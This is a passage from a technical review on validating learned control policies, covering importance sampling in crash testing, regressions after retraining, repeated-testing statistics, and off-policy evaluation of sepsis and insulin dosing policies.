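Testers can use importance sampling to convert the resulting crashes into a crash rate for normal traffic. They give a weight to each decision they have made more or less likely, then multiply these weights to get the weight for the whole drive. This works badly if they change the probabilities of too many decisions. Suppose a background driver makes 100 decisions, and the testers raise the chance that each is aggressive from 10 to 20 per cent. A drive with ten aggressive decisions would then count about 3,300 times as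 much as one with twenty, so a handful of drives could determine the whole estimate. Testers can reduce this problem by making the traffic hostile only at critical moments.

Feng and colleagues tested a real automated car among simulated vehicles, which could cut in dangerously without putting anyone at risk. The tests took place on the University of Michigan's urban test track in Ann Arbor and a highway track in nearby Ypsilanti, according to Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023).

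Feng and colleagues report that this approach evaluated the car between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than testing in normal traffic. Mcity advertises a thousandfold saving but also reports 99.99 per cent fewer test miles, which would be a ten-thousandfold saving. If Feng and colleagues' range applied to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million failure-free miles, the test would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. The actual saving would depend on the car and the kind of crash.

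Track tests that combine a real car with virtual traffic can reveal brake or steering problems that a simulator might miss. The car's cameras and radar cannot detect virtual vehicles, so testers have to supply the vehicles' positions to the driving software. The tests therefore probably reveal little about how well the car detects real traffic.

### When the simulator is wrong

In importance sampling, the weights depend on how often each hazard occurs in service, and running more staged tests cannot correct an error in that figure. Suppose testers assume that a vehicle pulls out in front of the car on one trip in 10,000, and the car crashes in half of those cases. They will calculate a rate of 5 crashes per 100,000 trips, however many tests they run. If vehicles actually pull out on one trip in 2,000, the true rate is 25 per 100,000.

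Testers need records of real operation to estimate how often hazards occur. Lee and colleagues used a traffic model based on radar data from across American airspace, and Feng and colleagues used recordings of normal driving. But such records contain few examples of rare hazards. A hazard that occurs once in 10,000 trips will appear about ten times in 100,000 recorded trips, and chance alone could easily make that count wrong by half.

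The simulator can also be wrong about how the policy copes with a hazard. If simulated tyres grip a wet road too well, the policy may crash in half of the staged tests when the real car would crash in nine out of ten. The estimated crash rate would then be 44 per cent too low. In *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation*, Liu (2026) proposes continually feeding data from real vehicles and roads into the simulator, but accepts that the results would still be limited by the model's accuracy and by how well they carry over to real driving.

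If the simulated tyres grip too little, a search program may find crashes that could never happen on a real road. Developers who retrain the policy on those crashes could make it worse at ordinary driving.

Importance sampling makes simulator errors easier to catch, because testers can get useful results from hundreds of tests and can run some of them on real equipment. If a real car crashes into a foam target in 45 of 50 staged tests and the simulated car crashes in only 25, the simulator clearly underestimates the risk from that hazard, and testers can correct the estimate. They can't make this comparison for a hazard they didn't think to stage.

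## How much of the evidence survives when the policy is retrained?

Because a retrained policy is a different network, some of the old version's test results may not apply to it. Repeating every test after each retraining is expensive, so developers have good reason to ask which results they can keep.

### How one repair changes other behaviour

Developers can't easily confine a repair to one kind of behaviour. Retraining adjusts a neural network's weights, the thousands or millions of numbers its behaviour depends on, and most weights affect what it does in many situations.

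Suppose a small training step raises the network's output f in situation s. In another situation s′, the output changes by roughly

$$\Delta f(s') \approx \eta\, \nabla f(s') \cdot \nabla f(s)$$

Here η is the step size, and ∇f(s) measures how sensitive the output in s is to each weight. If the outputs in s and s′ depended on entirely separate weights, the product would be zero and the output in s′ would not change. In practice they share weights, so the output in s′ changes too, sometimes harmfully.

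Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how far such changes spread in policies that play Atari games. These policies score each possible action and take the one with the highest score. A single training update, often based on 32 recorded moments, changed the preferred action in about 10 per cent of situations. The team had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median guess was 1,000.

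Many of the changes were harmless. In Pong, each update still altered about 5 per cent of the policy's choices after it had stopped improving, and it kept playing just as well. A retrained policy can therefore keep its average score while acting differently in many states, and testers can't tell from that score whether any of the differences are dangerous.

### Measured regressions

*Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) gives the clearest count of regressions. Guan and Li tested a driving policy in 1,708 simulated scenarios based on real traffic recordings, and it collided or left the road in 244 of them. They then tried two repairs. One used ordinary reinforcement learning, which could change every weight. The other froze the original network and added a second network that corrects its actions only in certain dangerous states.

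| | Original policy | All weights retrained | Frozen policy with added corrections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe scenarios repaired, out of 244 | – | 111 | 117 |
| Safe scenarios that became unsafe, out of 1,464 | – | 593 | 13 |
| Total unsafe scenarios | 244 | 726 | 140 |

Ordinary retraining fixed nearly half of the known failures but tripled the total number of failures. This is probably close to a worst case, because the training data came only from scenarios in which the original policy had failed, so the policy wasn't retrained on what it already did well. Guan and Li were also using ordinary retraining as a baseline for their own method.

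A policy can forget an old task even when the new one closely resembles it. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars to park in four kinds of space, in sequence, that differed only in angle. Policies trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, learned perpendicular parking and then largely lost the skill while learning to park at 25 degrees. By the end of the sequence, performance on the earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 0.904 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

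Another algorithm, SAC, kept its old skills for longer because it trains on a store of past experience, which held a million steps. Once new data had replaced much of the perpendicular parking data, the policy began to forget that task too. When the team mixed all four tasks throughout training, every algorithm learned them about as well as it had learned each one alone.

Retraining only on repairs can also teach a policy the wrong general habit. *AeroRSI* (2026), a paper on drones that navigate by camera and written instructions, explains that repairs often involve turning, so a drone trained only on repairs starts turning more during the rest of its flight. The paper proposes also training on states from successful flights and repairs from the previous round.

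Such mixing helps, but safety can still decline while the overall score rises. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) put a driving policy through five rounds of correction, training it on better manoeuvres rather than on rewards. Without replay of earlier corrections, the policy's overall score fell from 79.5 to 76.2 in the last round. With replay, it rose in every round, from 60.7 to 83.5. Even with replay, however, the collision score fell from 94.85 after the third round to 93.20 after the fifth, which increased its shortfall from a perfect 100 by about a third.

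Some repairs succeed without lasting damage. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (2021) repaired three policies for landing a simulated rocket, five times each. Fixing one safety property occasionally broke the other, but the method checked both after each round and continued until both held. All 15 repairs succeeded. *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (Eniser, Lin and colleagues, 2025) fed faulty states back into training, with less consistent results. Faults fell clearly in two of six simulated tasks and slightly in two more, while results in the other two were mixed.

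### Testing version after version

Testing one version after another can mislead developers in the same way as picking the best of several seeds, even if retraining breaks nothing. By the rule of three, a policy that fails once in 1,000 episodes has about a 5 per cent chance of passing a test of 3,000. Suppose developers test it, see a failure, retrain and test again with new episodes, and suppose none of their changes makes any real difference. After 20 versions, the chance that at least one has passed is

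$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The developers release the version that passed and accurately report 3,000 clean episodes, but the test no longer provides 95 per cent confidence.

Testing a retrained policy on the same 3,000 situations can make it look safer than it is. A policy that fails in one situation in 1,000 will fail in about three of them. If the developers add those three to the training data, the next version may handle them and pass, even though it still fails in one new situation in 1,000.

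Developers can avoid this by reserving a final test that they run only once, on the version they intend to release. The test takes another 3,000 episodes. If that version fails, testing its replacement is a second attempt, and two attempts give an unsafe policy nearly a 10 per cent chance of passing. To keep the total at 5 per cent, developers have to plan for two attempts from the start and require about 3,700 episodes without a failure in each.

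Testing each version in new situations prevents overfitting, but the pass mark also has to become stricter, because the 64 per cent problem arises even with fresh tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent allowance equally among all the tests. For 20 versions, each test can pass an unsafe policy at most 0.25 per cent of the time, which requires about 6,000 clean episodes.

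Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, studied the harder case in which developers keep updating a product and test each update on the same data. Several of the team worked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To limit what developers can learn about the data, the test reveals only whether a version passed. Even so, the developers can react differently to each result, so 20 rounds could lead to any of 2²⁰ − 1, or about a million, possible tests. Sharing the allowance among all of them makes each test very strict:

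| Testing rule | Clean episodes needed to rule out 1 failure in 1,000 | Chance that a policy ten times safer than this limit passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One version, tested once | 3,000 | 74% |
| Up to 20 versions, new situations each time | 6,000 | 55% |
| 20 successive updates, same situations, pass or fail only | 17,000 | 18% |

So the correction mainly hurts good policies, by making them fail their tests more often. The team's own methods reduce this problem. When a version passes, its share of the allowance goes to later tests, and the calculation accounts for the similar behavior of successive versions. In trials, these methods let through many more worthwhile updates while still controlling the error rate.

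*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes another way to reuse test data safely, but Feng, Pennello and colleagues say that existing methods with theoretical guarantees need immense datasets. Any method that hides the details of test results also makes faults harder to diagnose. Developers therefore need some tests whose failures they can study in full, and others that a separate team withholds from them. AMLAS-RL's verification team withholds tests in this way.

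### Small declines that add up

Developers often check only that a new version is about as good as the current one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, show how a product can get steadily worse under this check. They call the effect "bio-creep", a term from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last.

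Suppose a rule allows each update of a driving policy to crash up to 10 per cent more often than its predecessor if it also completes journeys faster. Ten updates that each used the full margin would all meet the rule, but the last would crash 2.6 times as often as the original policy. Gong and colleagues' last two rounds went in this direction, with a better total score and a slightly worse collision score.

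Comparing each version with the original as well as with its predecessor is an obvious protection, but it doesn't by itself control the errors that build up over many tests. In simulations of diagnostic software, performance often declined under simple approval rules. Rules that capped the expected number of bad approvals limited this decline and still approved most improvements. These simulations assumed that the patient population stayed the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the usual error controls fail when conditions change, as traffic and weather do.

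### Can the history of fixes predict the next version's safety?

Software engineers have long tried to use test records from earlier versions of a program to assess the latest one. In reliability growth modeling, they fit a curve to the time it took to find each fault, or to the failure probability after each fix. They then extend the curve to estimate the latest version's reliability without testing it from the beginning.

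Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment with six conventional programs. In one of them, the failure probability fell from 98 per cent of inputs to 0.08 per cent over six successive versions. The curve that fitted these results was

$$p_k \approx e^{\,0.236 - 1.415k}$$

where p_k is the probability that an input triggers fault number k. Each fix therefore makes the program about four times more reliable. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second and may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights needs a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. On this curve, the engineers would have to remove 23 faults to get there.

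The last of the 23 faults would appear about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. At real-time speed, finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Butler and Finelli also considered a slower system that takes one input a minute, and assumed that testers could run it 1,000 times faster than real time. Finding the last fault in the same program would still take 42 years.

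Part of this reasoning applies to retrained policies. Failure counts from realistic tests can be interpreted the same way for a frozen network as for a program, and rare faults take just as long to appear in the network.

The curve itself is much harder to justify for a network, because it assumes that each fix removes a fault and leaves the rest of the program about as good as before. Programmers sometimes introduce new faults too, but they can see which lines they changed. In Guan and Li's experiment, anyone who counted only the 111 repairs would have predicted a large improvement, but the number of unsafe scenarios had tripled.

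A network's faults are also hard to count. A drone that steers too weakly in gusts may do so to varying degrees across a range of wind speeds, and retraining can shrink that range without eliminating it. If the developers change the reward function or start again from a new seed, the next policy may have little in common with the earlier ones on the curve. They can still use the trend to judge whether another cycle is worth the effort, but they need tests of the final policy to decide whether to release it.

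### When old evidence still counts

Discarding all the old results would be wasteful if the new version provably acts like the old one almost everywhere. Guan and Li designed their second repair with this in mind. One network estimates whether the original policy can keep the car safe, starting from its current state. If it probably can't, and a second network estimates that the car can still return to a state the original policy can handle, a gate opens and the corrections take effect. Once the car returns to such a state, the gate closes and the original policy drives exactly as before.

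In an episode where the gate never opens, both versions do the same thing, so the old evidence still applies. This gives a limit on the new failure probability:

$$P_{\text{new}} \le P_{\text{old}} + q f$$

Here q is the share of episodes in which the gate opens, and f is the chance that the new version fails in one of them. Suppose the gate opens on one trip in 100, and the developers want the repair to add no more than one failure per 100,000 trips. They need to show that f is below one in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 failure-free trips in which the gate opens. Without the gate, they would need about 300,000 failure-free trips to rule out a failure rate of one in 100,000.

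The gate doesn't always open at the right time, because it relies on neural networks to estimate which states are safe. It opened in about 85 (5.8 per cent) of the scenarios that the original policy had handled safely. If the simulator is deterministic, all 13 regressions must be among those 85, so about 15 per cent of these unnecessary interventions caused a failure. Testers would need to concentrate on these interventions.

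Ordinary retraining has no built-in check that the new policy must pass, but developers can measure how far its choices have shifted from the old policy's. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the size of this shift predicts how much a model forgets, and that reinforcement learning tends to cause smaller shifts than training on examples. Three of the four tasks involved language models and the fourth a simulated robot, so the evidence for control policies is limited. The average shift can also hide a rare but deadly change, just as the average reward can.

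Developers also cannot assume that a small change in the task means a small change in behaviour, as the parking experiment shows. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the link between forgetting and task similarity an open problem, not yet quantified for reinforcement learning.

Evidence about things other than the network often survives better. Retraining doesn't change how often vehicles pull out or how well tyres grip, so hazard lists, traffic statistics and simulator checks remain useful unless the new policy gets into situations those checks never covered. Evidence about a reward function can carry over too. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), researchers repaired reward functions for three simulated tasks and used them to train new policies from different seeds, which performed almost as well as possible.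 But the blood glucose control policy got worse with much longer training, so the evidence held only for runs of about the original length.

Developers can also learn more from each test by running the old and new versions in identical situations. Suppose the old version fails in 20 of 10,000 situations and the new one in 10. If the versions were equally safe and tested in different situations, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur by chance about one time in 20. Now suppose they were tested in the same situations, and the new version fixed ten of the old failures and added none. If the versions were equally safe, all ten differences would favour the new one only about one time in 1,000. This is strong evidence that the new version is safer, though it may still not be safe enough to release.

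### Regression suites, shadow operation and staged release

After every retraining cycle, developers rerun a regression suite, a fixed set of situations that includes ones the old version handled well. A suite containing only Guan and Li's 244 failures would have revealed the 111 repairs but none of the 593 regressions. Developers also have to keep part of the suite out of training, or passing it will mean little.

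In shadow operation, the new version receives live data and chooses actions, but the old version stays in control. Testers can look for disagreements between the two versions on real roads or in real airspace without putting anyone at risk. But the old version's actions determine what happens next. If the new version would have braked later, testers see its first different choice but not what would have happened afterward.

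*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) includes an example of what such tests can miss. After researchers gave a driving model called AutoVLA extra training in which its choices did not affect what happened next, its rate of collisions with pedestrians in a simulator rose from 35.6 to 74.9 per cent. Further training in which its choices did have consequences cut the rate to 12.3 per cent. Developers who use shadow operation therefore need to replay the disagreements in a simulator and let the new version act.

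A policy can then be given limited authority, either advising a human controller, as in the trial proposed for British airspace, or flying with a safety pilot aboard, as on the X-62A.

Staged release puts a new version into a small part of the fleet first. This limits the harm a worse version can do, even when the first stage is too small to be likely to reveal the problem. Suppose retraining raises the rate of serious crashes from one in 10 million miles to one in a million. If 50 cars drive 200 miles a day each, they will cover 300,000 miles in a month, with only a 26 per cent chance of a serious crash. The developers will probably see nothing wrong and extend the release. But if they had started with 5,000 cars, they could have expected about 30 serious crashes in that month.

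More frequent events, such as hard braking or minor collisions, can give an earlier warning if they rise along with serious crashes. Even Waymo, by its own account, has driven too few miles with each software version to judge the versions separately, so its road record may not show whether one version was more dangerous than the last.

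## How is a treatment policy validated when it cannot be tried on patients first?

Developers can test each new version of a driving or flight policy in a simulator before it controls a real vehicle. For many illnesses, no simulator can reliably predict how a patient would respond to a different treatment, and letting an untested policy choose real patients' doses would be unethical. Developers of treatment policies therefore usually start from hospital records, which show what doctors did and how their patients fared.

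Off-policy evaluation uses records of past treatment to estimate how patients would have fared under a new policy. The mathematics is the same as for importance sampling in crash tests, but medical testers can't stage the situations they need and have only the treatments that doctors happened to give.

### A treatment with two decisions

Suppose doctors choose a high or low dose of a drug in the morning and again in the evening. A hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half mildly ill and half severely ill. At each decision, doctors gave the high dose to 10 per cent of the mildly ill and 50 per cent of the severely ill. Developers want to evaluate a policy that gives everyone the high dose both times.

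| | Mildly ill | Severely ill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients in the records | 500 | 500 |
| Chance of receiving two high doses | 1% | 25% |
| Patients who received two high doses | 5 | 125 |
| Survivors among them | 5 | 75 |
| Weight of each patient | 100 | 4 |

Of the 130 patients who received two high doses, 80 survived, or 62 per cent. That is too low an estimate for the hospital as a whole, because nearly all of the 130 were severely ill. Developers correct for this by counting each mildly ill patient as 100 people and each severely ill patient as four. The 80 survivors then count as 800 out of 1,000, so the estimated survival rate is 80 per cent.

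The general formula is

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here n is the number of patients and R_i is the outcome for patient i, which is 1 for survival and 0 for death. The fraction is the new policy's probability of choosing treatment a_t for a patient in state s_t, divided by the doctors' probability of choosing it. Multiplying these fractions over all the decisions gives the patient's weight w_i. If the new policy always makes the same choice in a given state, a patient whose doctor departed from it even once has a weight of zero.

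The five mildly ill patients have a huge influence on this estimate. If one of them had died, it would have dropped from 80 to 70 per cent. Statisticians measure the problem with the effective sample size, for which *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) gives the usual formula:

$$n_e = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

In the example it comes to about 19. The 1,000 records are worth roughly as much as 19 patients treated under the new policy.

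Longer treatments leave even less evidence. If doctors agree with the new policy 80 per cent of the time at each decision, only about 5 per cent of patients will receive the treatment it recommends at 13 decisions in a row. If they agree half the time, about one patient in 8,000 will. Bongers, a researcher at the Dutch institute CWI, calls this the curse of horizon.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) measured the effect on real records of patients with sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. They trained a policy to make a treatment decision every four hours and evaluated it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had received the policy's recommended treatment every time. Those patients also had shorter stays, averaging about 15 hours, compared with 52 hours for patients in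 general. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

Weighted importance sampling, which divides by the total weight instead of by n, can make the estimate steadier. If only three mildly ill patients had received two high doses and all had survived, the ordinary estimate would have fallen to 60 per cent, but the weighted estimate only to 75 per cent. However, the weighted estimate is biased towards the outcomes of the patients whose treatment happened to match the policy.

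### Information missing from the records

The weights can correct only for differences that appear in the records. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but half of them look clammy, which doctors notice and nobody writes down. Doctors give a drug to most of the clammy patients and few of the others:

| | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
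| Clammy | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Not clammy | 100 | 8 (8%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All patients | 500 | 168 (34%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

The drug cuts deaths by a fifth in both groups, yet patients who received it died almost twice as often as those who did not. Developers who had only the records would estimate that 18 per cent of patients would die if no one received the drug. In fact 30 per cent would die, compared with 24 per cent if everyone received it.

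Hidden confounding occurs when the records omit a factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. It can make the estimate of a policy's performance wrong, and adding more records only makes the wrong estimate more precise. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can confirm that the records contain every such factor, so developers have to ask clinicians whether anything important is missing.

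### The AI Clinician

Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluid and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels to raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to look for a better dosing policy in the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital.

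The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour steps and sorted the patients' conditions into 750 states. Combining five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor gave 25 possible actions. From the records, they estimated how likely each action was to move a patient from one state to another. They used these estimates as a crude simulator to calculate the best policy, with a reward of 100 for a patient who survived 90 days and −100 for one who died.

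The team built 500 models, each from a different grouping of the patients, and used held-out patients to choose the policy with the best worst-case estimate. They then evaluated it on 79,073 admissions to other hospitals, because the best of 500 policies may have scored well partly by chance.

The policy scored 84.5 by weighted importance sampling, and the doctors scored 56.9. If discounting is ignored, those scores correspond to mortality of about 8 per cent under the policy and 22 per cent under the doctors. The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and would have had patients on vasopressors 30 per cent of the time instead of 17. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to the policy's recommendations.

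Such a large fall in deaths would be extraordinary. The team reported that every new treatment tried in the previous 10 to 15 years had failed to reduce sepsis deaths.

### The criticisms and the reply

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors also beat the doctors in most of the 500 models. Doctors withhold both treatments mainly from patients who don't need them, so the patients whose care matches this policy are the healthiest ones. Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's creators, had found the same problem in their own estimates months before the AI Clinician appeared.

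In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) accept this explanation for the no-treatment policy but argue that it can't explain their own policy's score, because their policy gives more vasopressor than doctors do. This shows that the policy's score doesn't come from withholding treatment, but the patients whose treatment matched the policy could still be unusual in other ways.

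They also report that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time. That is reassuring about single decisions but much less so about a whole course of treatment, because at 5 per cent agreement only one patient in 8,000 would match the policy for three decisions in a row.

The low mortality among patients whose doses matched the policy's is weak evidence too. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. In both graphs, patients appeared to do best when the doses they received matched the policy's. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that usually recommends small doses will produce this pattern.

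Jeter and colleagues also tried to reproduce the work, using 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. One patient's blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours while their version of the policy recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues object that this was a different model, trained on different patients, and that one case proves little. The objection is fair, but Gottesman and colleagues also saw learned policies recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm gave higher scores to options with no recorded bad outcomes. The AI Clinician's designers tried to prevent this by excluding treatments that doctors rarely gave.

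The four-hour steps are another weakness. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover after a vasopressor within one step. The four-hour average may then look normal, so the algorithm could learn to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them. Komorowski and colleagues agree that four hours is coarse and describe it as a compromise with the available data.

The original paper called for clinical trials, and the reply describes the system as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

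Later experiments have studied how doctors respond to its advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 written patient scenarios. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* used six simulated patients and included some deliberately unsafe recommendations. Such experiments can show whether doctors follow unsafe advice, but they can't show whether the system's recommendations save patients' lives.

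### When to start vasopressin

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied the narrower decision of when to add vasopressin in septic shock, a condition in which blood pressure stays dangerously low. The patients were already receiving another vasopressor, norepinephrine, and each hour the policy chose whether to add vasopressin. The team trained the policy on 3,608 patients in California and evaluated it mainly on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

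The policy would have started vasopressin in 87 per cent of those patients, compared with 31 per cent for doctors. It also tended to start the drug earlier and while patients were on lower doses of norepinephrine. Weighted importance sampling favoured the policy, and in a separate analysis the odds of death were 19 per cent lower when doctors' decisions matched its recommendations.

That result depends on choices the team made in the analysis. The link with survival was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps, gave the parts of the reward equal weight, or lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95. The team also calculated that an unmeasured variable could explain the whole result if it were associated with both following the policy and surviving by a factor of about 1.46. The records didn't include the source of the infection or how soon doctors controlled it,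 and either could plausibly have an effect that large.

Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, also raise a problem with the reward function, which deducted 20 points for a death but added one whenever the norepinephrine dose fell. Ignoring discounting, 20 such reductions would offset the penalty for a death, a flaw similar to that of the driving rewards that penalised crashes too lightly. Murray and colleagues consider the benefit larger than earlier evidence would suggest. Combined results from randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs show about 5 per cent fewer deaths, a difference that chance could explain.

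Kalimouttou and colleagues say the policy needs randomised trials before doctors use it at the bedside, and HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to introduce it in real clinical settings. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a separate trial comparing earlier with later vasopressin in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Because that trial uses two fixed dose thresholds, it may show whether starting early saves lives, but it won't test whether the learned policy picks the right moment for each patient.

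### Why insulin is easier

Blood glucose responds to insulin within hours, and patients measure it several times a day, so a policy gets prompt feedback on each dose. In sepsis, by contrast, the AI Clinician had only one outcome, survival or death, for a series of decisions.

Developers also have better simulators. *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the UVA/Padova simulator, which models meals, insulin absorption, glucose sensors and pumps for a set of virtual patients. The FDA accepts it for testing before clinical trials.

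In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed a policy from patient records and then tested it on patients. Their system, RL-DITR, adjusts insulin doses for people in hospital with type 2 diabetes. They first used the records of 12,981 patients to train a model that predicts glucose levels, then trained the policy against that model while teaching it to imitate doctors' doses. Staying close to doctors' practice makes a policy easier to evaluate from records, but leaves less room to improve on that practice.

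The glucose model's predictions were off by an average of 2.1 mmol/L, and the target range runs only from 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L. A patient with a predicted level of 6.0 could therefore be below that range.

The team next compared the policy with 15 doctors on 40 past cases, using an expert panel's doses as the standard. The policy's average error was 1.18 units of insulin, compared with 1.46 for junior, 1.27 for intermediate and 0.95 for senior doctors. The team then made a further comparison at other hospitals and tested the policy within a working hospital's computer system before running a trial in 16 patients.

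Average daily glucose in the trial fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and none of the 16 patients had a severe episode of low blood sugar. But every patient received the policy's treatment, so there was no comparison group, and glucose may fall in hospital anyway with regular meals and close supervision. With so few patients, the risk of a severe episode could still be as high as about 17 per cent per patient.

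Kalimouttou and colleagues cite two later clinical studies. In one, from 2024, Jafar and colleagues tested a learned adviser for people who inject insulin several times a day, both in simulation and in patients. The other, REINFORCE, was a trial that used reinforcement learning to personalise messages about taking medication. A badly chosen message is much less dangerous than a badly chosen dose, so success in such a trial is weak evidence that a dosing policy is safe.

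### From records to a randomised trial

RL-DITR followed one version of a sequence that exposes patients to risk gradually. Developers first estimate the policy's performance from patient records, then run it silently, without its recommendations affecting care. Next they let it advise doctors under supervision, and finally they compare it with usual care in a randomised trial.

Patient records can reveal common problems, such as a policy that withholds treatment from the sickest patients. They are poor evidence about rare harms because so few patients received the treatment the policy would have chosen. If none of the 25 such patients in Gottesman and colleagues' study had suffered a particular harm, the true risk could still have been 11 per cent.

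In silent running, the medical equivalent of shadow operation, the policy receives live data but doctors don't see its recommendations. According to *TRIAGE*, this can show whether live data differ from the data used in development. It would catch one weakness that Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge in the AI Clinician, which had access to some laboratory results before a doctor would have received them. Senior doctors can also review thousands of silent recommendations for obvious errors, but they can't see how patients would have fared on the recommended doses, so they may miss an error that looks reasonable. *Transforming sepsis management* also raises the ethical problem that a silent system may detect that a patient is in danger without alerting anyone.

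Developers who check the results as they come in may be tempted to stop as soon as the policy looks better than the doctors. Bongers explains that ordinary confidence intervals are valid only if the sample size doesn't depend on the results. He and his colleagues are developing wider intervals that remain valid however often developers check the results.

Once doctors see the policy's advice, the test covers the doctor and the policy together. If no patient comes to harm, either the policy was safe or the doctors caught its mistakes. Developers can partly distinguish these explanations by recording every recommendation that a doctor rejects, and why. But this won't reveal the mistakes that doctors accepted, and a busy doctor who has come to trust the system may accept more of them.

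A randomised trial deals with hidden confounding, because chance decides which patients the policy treats. It is the best way to find out whether the policy saves more lives than usual care. If the policy reduced mortality from 20 per cent under usual care to 18 per cent, a trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. Even a large trial can miss a rare harm.

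Suppose the policy also gives a fatal dose to one patient in 5,000. There is a 30 per cent chance that this won't happen in the trial. If it happens once, that death will be one of about 1,080 in that group, and investigators may well attribute it to sepsis. The trial would correctly show that the policy saves lives. If hospitals then used the policy for a million patients a year, it would still kill about 200 of them through an error that developers might have been able to fix.

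Investigators can look for fatal dosing errors by reviewing each case, but they would have to treat 15,000 patients without finding one to rule out a rate of one in 5,000. Comparing totals between the policy and usual care would take far more patients. If such errors already occur in one patient in 5,000 under usual care, investigators would need about 118,000 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the policy had doubled the rate.

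Hospitals therefore have to keep monitoring patients after a successful trial. Retraining makes this harder, because the trial tested one version of the policy and no hospital can recruit another 12,000 patients for every update.

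## What can be guaranteed by proof, statistical certificate or run-time protection?

Developers who can't repeat a huge trial after every retraining need evidence that doesn't require waiting for rare failures. They can try to prove that the policy never takes a certain action, or use a statistical rule with a known error rate to decide whether to release it. They can also accept that the policy will sometimes be wrong and install a separate system to stop it from doing harm.

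### Proving that one decision is safe

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a written requirement in every case the requirement covers. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot that uses laser range readings to choose whether to drive forward, turn left or turn right. The requirement is that the robot never drives forward when an obstacle is directly ahead, even if its readings are slightly wrong.

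The developers write down the set X of readings that the sensor could produce in that situation, and the set Y of outputs that would be unsafe. A program called a verifier then looks for a violation:

$$\text{violation} \iff \text{there is some } x \in X \text{ with } f(x) \in Y$$

Here f is the policy's network. If no such reading exists, the proof covers every reading in X, including those nobody would think to test. If one exists, the verifier can often return it, which gives the developers a reproducible failure to use in the next retraining cycle.

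The verifier can't try every reading, because there are infinitely many. Instead, it calculates limits on what the network could output. Suppose the obstacle is 1 metre away and the sensor can be wrong by up to 10 centimetres, so the reading d lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Suppose also that the network has only two internal units:

$$a = \max(0,\, d-1), \qquad b = \max(0,\, 1-d)$$

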